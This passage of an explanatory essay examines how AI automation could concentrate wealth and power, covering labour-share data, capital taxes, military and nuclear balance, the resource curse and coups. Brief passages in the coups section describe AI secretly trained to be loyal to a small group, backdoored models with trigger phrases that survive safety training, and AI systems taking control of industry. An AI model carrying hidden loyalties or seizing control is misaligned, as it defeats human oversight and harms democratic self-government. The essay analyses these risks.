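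Owners' spending in the model is

c = κW^φ

where W is their wealth, κ is a constant, and φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, an owner who becomes four times as rich spends only twice as much.

The economy can then settle in one of two states, one with little capital and no AI at work, and the other with a lot of capital and as much AI as firms can use. Optimism can move the economy from the first to the second, because high share prices cause the investment that later justifies them. A loss of confidence can send it back. Caballero therefore rejects a simple choice between a bubble and sound valuations.

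Caballero cites an estimate that planned American data centres and their power supply could cost about 2.8% of GDP a year from 2026 to 2032, compared with 2.4% for the railways in their day. That shows how much saving the boom would need, but not whether the loop is operating. Unlike Trammell and Patel's model, Caballero's limits the amount of AI that firms can use, so returns eventually fall again. Owners end up far richer but earn low interest, which would slow any further divergence between them.

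### What today's figures show

American workers received 52.8% of business income in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The earlier figures in the table come from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) and Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

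| Period | US labour share |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Most of the time since 2010 | 54–57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

Most of the fall in the labour share since 2000 had therefore happened by about 2010, long before companies used today's AI. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) study earlier automation as a possible cause of both the falling labour share and rising wealth inequality. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that the economist Gregory Daco thinks the recent productivity gains, which have outpaced wages, predate AI.

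Ownership of companies is already very unequal. By Trammell and Patel's figures for 2023, the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% owned 39%, and the poorer half owned 1%. Private companies, which fewer people can invest in, have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. Ordinary shareholders own a little of the leading AI companies indirectly, because listed companies such as Amazon and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI.

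These figures are good evidence of who would start with an advantage, but very weak evidence of whether that advantage would compound. Workers still earn more than half of business income, and the return on capital still depends on having people to use it. The case for compounding would be stronger if the return on capital stayed high while capital per worker grew several times faster than it does now.

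### What taxes or public ownership would change

A tax on capital slows the growth of large fortunes. To stop the first owner's wealth in the earlier example from growing faster than the other's, the tax would have to take three quarters of her 20% return. She would save 80% of the remaining 5%, so her wealth would grow by 4% a year, like the other owner's. Trammell and Patel recommend high, progressive taxes on capital and especially on large inheritances. They accept that this would slow growth by discouraging saving. Such taxes would also require international agreement, since investors could put their new machines in a country with lower taxes. An investor earning a 5% return takes about a decade to have twice as much capital there as at home, while one earning 100% takes no more than a year.

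Albrecht objects that workers would end up bearing the tax. If savers insist on a 5% return after a 50% tax, machines have to earn 10% before it, so investors build fewer of them and workers have less equipment. This is a serious problem while people and machines still work together, but not if output follows Y = AK + BL, where wages don't depend on the number of machines. Capital taxes would also raise far more relative to wages. If the labour share were 5%, a 10% tax on all capital income would raise almost twice what workers earned in total.

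Tom Holden, another critic, would tax what people consume instead of what they own. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But the same people would still own the machines and hold any power that came with them.

Broad public ownership would give everyone capital income directly, for example through a fund that paid equal dividends. This need not mean central planning, because even a state that owned all the capital could let AI-run firms compete with each other. A fund that owned only part of the economy would lose ground to private owners unless it reinvested as much of its return as they did. If it started with half of all capital and paid out 80% of a 20% annual return, while private owners reinvested 80% of theirs, its share would fall to about a tenth in twenty years.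 It could keep its half by paying out only a fifth of its return. Dividends would then start at 4% of the fund's value instead of 16%, but grow by 16% a year.

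## How could control of automated industry become political and military power?

A country with far more automated industry than its rivals could build more weapons without more workers or soldiers. It would need a very large lead before it could ignore a rival's nuclear weapons, and if industry doubled only once a year, rivals would have time to react. Inside a country, rulers who no longer needed people to pay taxes, work or fight would have less reason to answer to them. Research on oil states gives this worry some support, but it mainly suggests that oil helps dictators stay in power. There is less evidence that oil ends established democracies.

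### From factories to weapons

American war planners paid for some of Leontief's input-output tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms. Today a country that wants more drones needs people to build and use them. Binder argues that an automated economy would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers. A country with few people and a large automated industry could then have much more firepower than a populous country without one.

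A rival can partly make up for a smaller economy by spending a larger share of it on its military. If the leader spends 5% of its output on its military, a rival with a quarter of the output can match it by spending 20%. The leader's military spending exceeds the rival's entire output only when the leader's economy is more than 20 times as large. If two countries start out equal and the leader doubles its output every year, it needs more than four years to get that far ahead, even if the rival doesn't grow.

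In a podcast for Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a much lower threshold. They suggest that an economy twice the size of a rival's could have a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The 30-year figure probably comes from how long rich economies have taken to double. But an economy can also be twice as large because it has more people or factories. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet economy was roughly half the size of the American one during much of the Cold War, and Soviet weapons were not 30 years behind. The claim is more plausible if the leader doubled its output through inventions it kept secret.

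Armed forces also have to learn to use what industry can make. According to *Engines of power*, a study of electricity's military effects, electrification let industry produce far more equipment but took many decades to spread through the armed forces. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz worries that American companies will lead in AI while the American government adopts it slowly. China might put the technology to use sooner even if it gets it later. The leading country's weapons may also depend on its rival's factories. War on the Rocks reports that many of the electrical components that are changing the battlefield have ties to China.

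Cheap weapons can help the weaker side. In *Technological Change and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Hammes expects new technologies, including AI and robotics, to spread military power to smaller states and groups. That would make invasions more expensive, but it wouldn't let a small country win a long war against an opponent that could replace its losses every week.

### Nuclear weapons and the temptation to act early

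A country with nuclear weapons can deter the leader in automated industry without matching its factories, if it can convince the leader that some of the country's own warheads would survive a first strike and reach their targets.

A huge industry could weaken this deterrent by building defences in bulk. Suppose the rival can launch 200 warheads and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one. With one interceptor per warhead, 40 warheads get through on average. With four per warhead the average is 0.3, and with six, or only 1,200 interceptors in total, it is about 0.01. But this assumes that interceptors fail independently. A good decoy could fool all six, and the rival could deliver some bombs by other means, so very few leaders would risk their largest cities on such a calculation.

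The leader could also try to find the weapons before the rival used them. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and AI might also help submarines hide. None of the security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed felt confident predicting AI's effects.

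A secure nuclear deterrent can make an invasion too dangerous, but a threat to destroy cities is hardly credible as a response to lost export markets or to mining on the Moon. A country that leads in automated industry could therefore gain a great deal of power over a nuclear-armed rival without attacking it.

Rivals who expected to become helpless would have a reason to act before then. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on this danger. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give its owner dominance, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres.

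Sabotage is easiest while there are only a few large targets, such as the biggest data centres. Thousands of automated factories would be much harder to stop, so a rival that waited for clear evidence of an industrial explosion might act too late. But acting early would risk a war over a threat that might never materialise.

The danger depends on how fast industry grows. If industry doubles every year, other countries have several years to copy the technology, rearm or combine their industries in an alliance. The leader could try to divide such an alliance by offering cheap robots to countries that stayed out. If industry doubled every month, a 20-fold gap could open in under five months, and few alliances could agree on a response that quickly.

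### Rulers who don't need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens pay most of the taxes, so a government that wants revenue has to keep them productive. Citizens also serve as soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Even dictators need educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

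The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites accepted democracy because the poor could otherwise revolt, and because the right to vote was a more believable promise than a one-time handout. *Extreme power concentration* applies this idea to AI. An elite has less reason to share power if its machines can keep working through a strike and put down a revolt. Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", comparing such an elite with rulers who can ignore their people because they live off oil.

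Retired people in rich democracies have political influence even though most of them do no paid work, armies don't draft them, and they often receive more from the government than they pay in taxes. Politicians court them because they vote. But votes give them this influence only while officials, judges and soldiers respect elections, so automating the government and the army could be more dangerous for democracy than automating factories.

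### Evidence from oil states

The "resource curse" is the hypothesis that wealth from oil or minerals makes countries less democratic and less developed. As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains, rulers who can live off natural resources have less reason to educate people or grant them freedoms. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse".

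In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and region. Low taxes, generous public spending and strong security forces seemed to explain part of the difference. But oil countries differ from others in many ways that such a comparison can't fully account for, and some were dictatorships long before they found oil.

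Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to solve this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over many decades, in some cases from the 19th century, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. They found no such general pattern, and in some tests resource income seemed to help democracy slightly.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross then reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did make a move to democracy less likely, but only from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments took over their countries' oil industries. If Andersen and Ross are right, the damage comes from money that goes straight to the rulers, whatever the country produces.

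Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) tests part of the mechanism more directly, using an experiment across 356 neighbourhoods of a Congolese city. The government collected property tax in some neighbourhoods, chosen at random, and not in others. Few people paid, but residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. This is good evidence that taxation makes people demand more from the state. It doesn't show that the state gave them more, or that citizens of a long-established democracy would lose interest if their taxes stopped.

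The comparison with oil fails in several ways. An oil state usually owns its oil, whereas private companies own most of today's AI. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a fall in labour's share of income and finds that the government's deficit gets worse, because governments tax labour more heavily than capital. Unlike a state that owns its oil, such a government has to get revenue from the owners of capital, and might end up answering to them instead of to voters.

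Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil, and it stayed one. Most rich countries would likewise enter an automated economy with courts, elections and a free press. But oil states still need soldiers, police and clerks. Full automation would remove that need too, so in this respect the comparison with oil states understates the danger.

The curse can also affect countries whose citizens are fairly comfortable. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, oil money pays for public services and many government jobs, but citizens have little say in who governs them. The same could happen in a rich automated economy. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

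### Coups, gradual decline and lawful wealth

People could lose political control suddenly, through a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that a leader who wants to seize power has always needed many others to cooperate. If AI systems do the work of officers and officials and obey whoever commands them, the leader no longer needs people who could refuse. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raises the same concern about robot soldiers, but notes that individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt a large automated system.

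A coup could also come from outside government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a few people at an AI company could keep the most capable systems for themselves, or secretly train AI to be loyal to them before the army buys it. Hiding behaviour in a model is already possible on a small scale. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a language model can have hidden behaviour that is triggered by a particular phrase and survives later safety training. Nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty could guide an AI through something as complicated as a coup.

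Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that doesn't require anyone to plot to seize power. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, and a ministry asks AI to draft laws because the drafts are better. Each step makes sense, but people gradually lose the ability to change course. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

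*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Workers who had lost their jobs could vote for restrictions or block data centres. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI would make even authoritarian states less secure, because more of their citizens would be redundant and angry, and they would have AI agents that threats of punishment cannot control. These objections are strongest in the early years, while governments still need people to keep order, and become weaker once machines can do the policing.

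Third, a few owners could gain power while obeying the law. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei imagines AI companies worth about $30 trillion, with about $3 trillion in yearly revenue. A founder who owned 5% of such a company would have about $1.5 trillion and could outspend every political party in the world. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he is uncomfortable with how much power has already become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident".

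Wealth doesn't always bring lasting power, though. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Owners can also lose to the state. According to an article in ProMarket, business leaders who are influential in a democracy have quickly given in to threats from a would-be authoritarian. So where the law no longer protects wealth, the people who command the police matter more than the wealthy.

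AI systems themselves might also end up in control of the industry, as *All Watched Over* (2026) warns.

### How political favours add to an economic lead

Political influence can make an economic lead grow. Governments buy AI, issue building permits, subsidise power plants and decide who may import chips. A company that gets favourable decisions earns more, and can spend some of the extra money lobbying for more of them. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the others, Davidson imagines a leading AI company that also makes the government so reliant on its services that officials hesitate to act against it. A head start is worth more when growth is fast, so even getting a permit a year early could matter a great deal.

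Current American policy helps the AI companies that are already ahead. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to promote exports of American AI. The Council of Economic Advisers presents such measures as groundwork for American dominance. This doesn't show that lobbying caused the policies, since a government worried about China might have adopted them anyway. Amodei thinks the incentives are already unhealthy because data centres account for a substantial part of American growth, so the government needs the companies to do well, and the companies are reluctant to criticise the government.

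A government that grants a company favours can also punish it by taking away the permits and export licences it depends on. The threat of losing them gives the government power over the company as well. According to Binder, the American government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

### Safeguards and their problems

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and they want outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties. This would restore something like the check that human officers provide when they refuse to take part. But the people most able to stage a coup may also control the training, and armies want weapons that follow orders. Auditors would also need to find loyalties that somebody had worked hard to hide.

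Governments could keep people in the police and the army even after machines could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this hard, because a country that insisted on human soldiers might lose to one that didn't. This pressure is weaker in domestic policing, because no foreign rival gains if a country keeps human officers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI. No single group could then easily shut the others out. But wide access also helps people who want to build biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. A data centre's location also matters little if its owner can switch it off from abroad.

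The ProMarket article proposes a "political antitrust" that would break up webs of shared ownership even when they don't harm consumers. Smaller companies would have less influence over the government, but they might also be less able to resist it, which could make it easier for the state to seize power.

*Position* argues for taxing AI early, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. But a state that lives on AI taxes is what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Paying the revenue straight to citizens, or giving them shares in the machines, would at least keep it out of the rulers' hands. Amodei fears that democracy could fail once the economy no longer needs most people, and Mowshowitz replies in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that no distribution of wealth would restore the leverage those people had lost. He is probably right about the leverage that comes from work.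 Money could still pay for lawyers, newspapers and opposition parties, but only while the government allowed them to operate.
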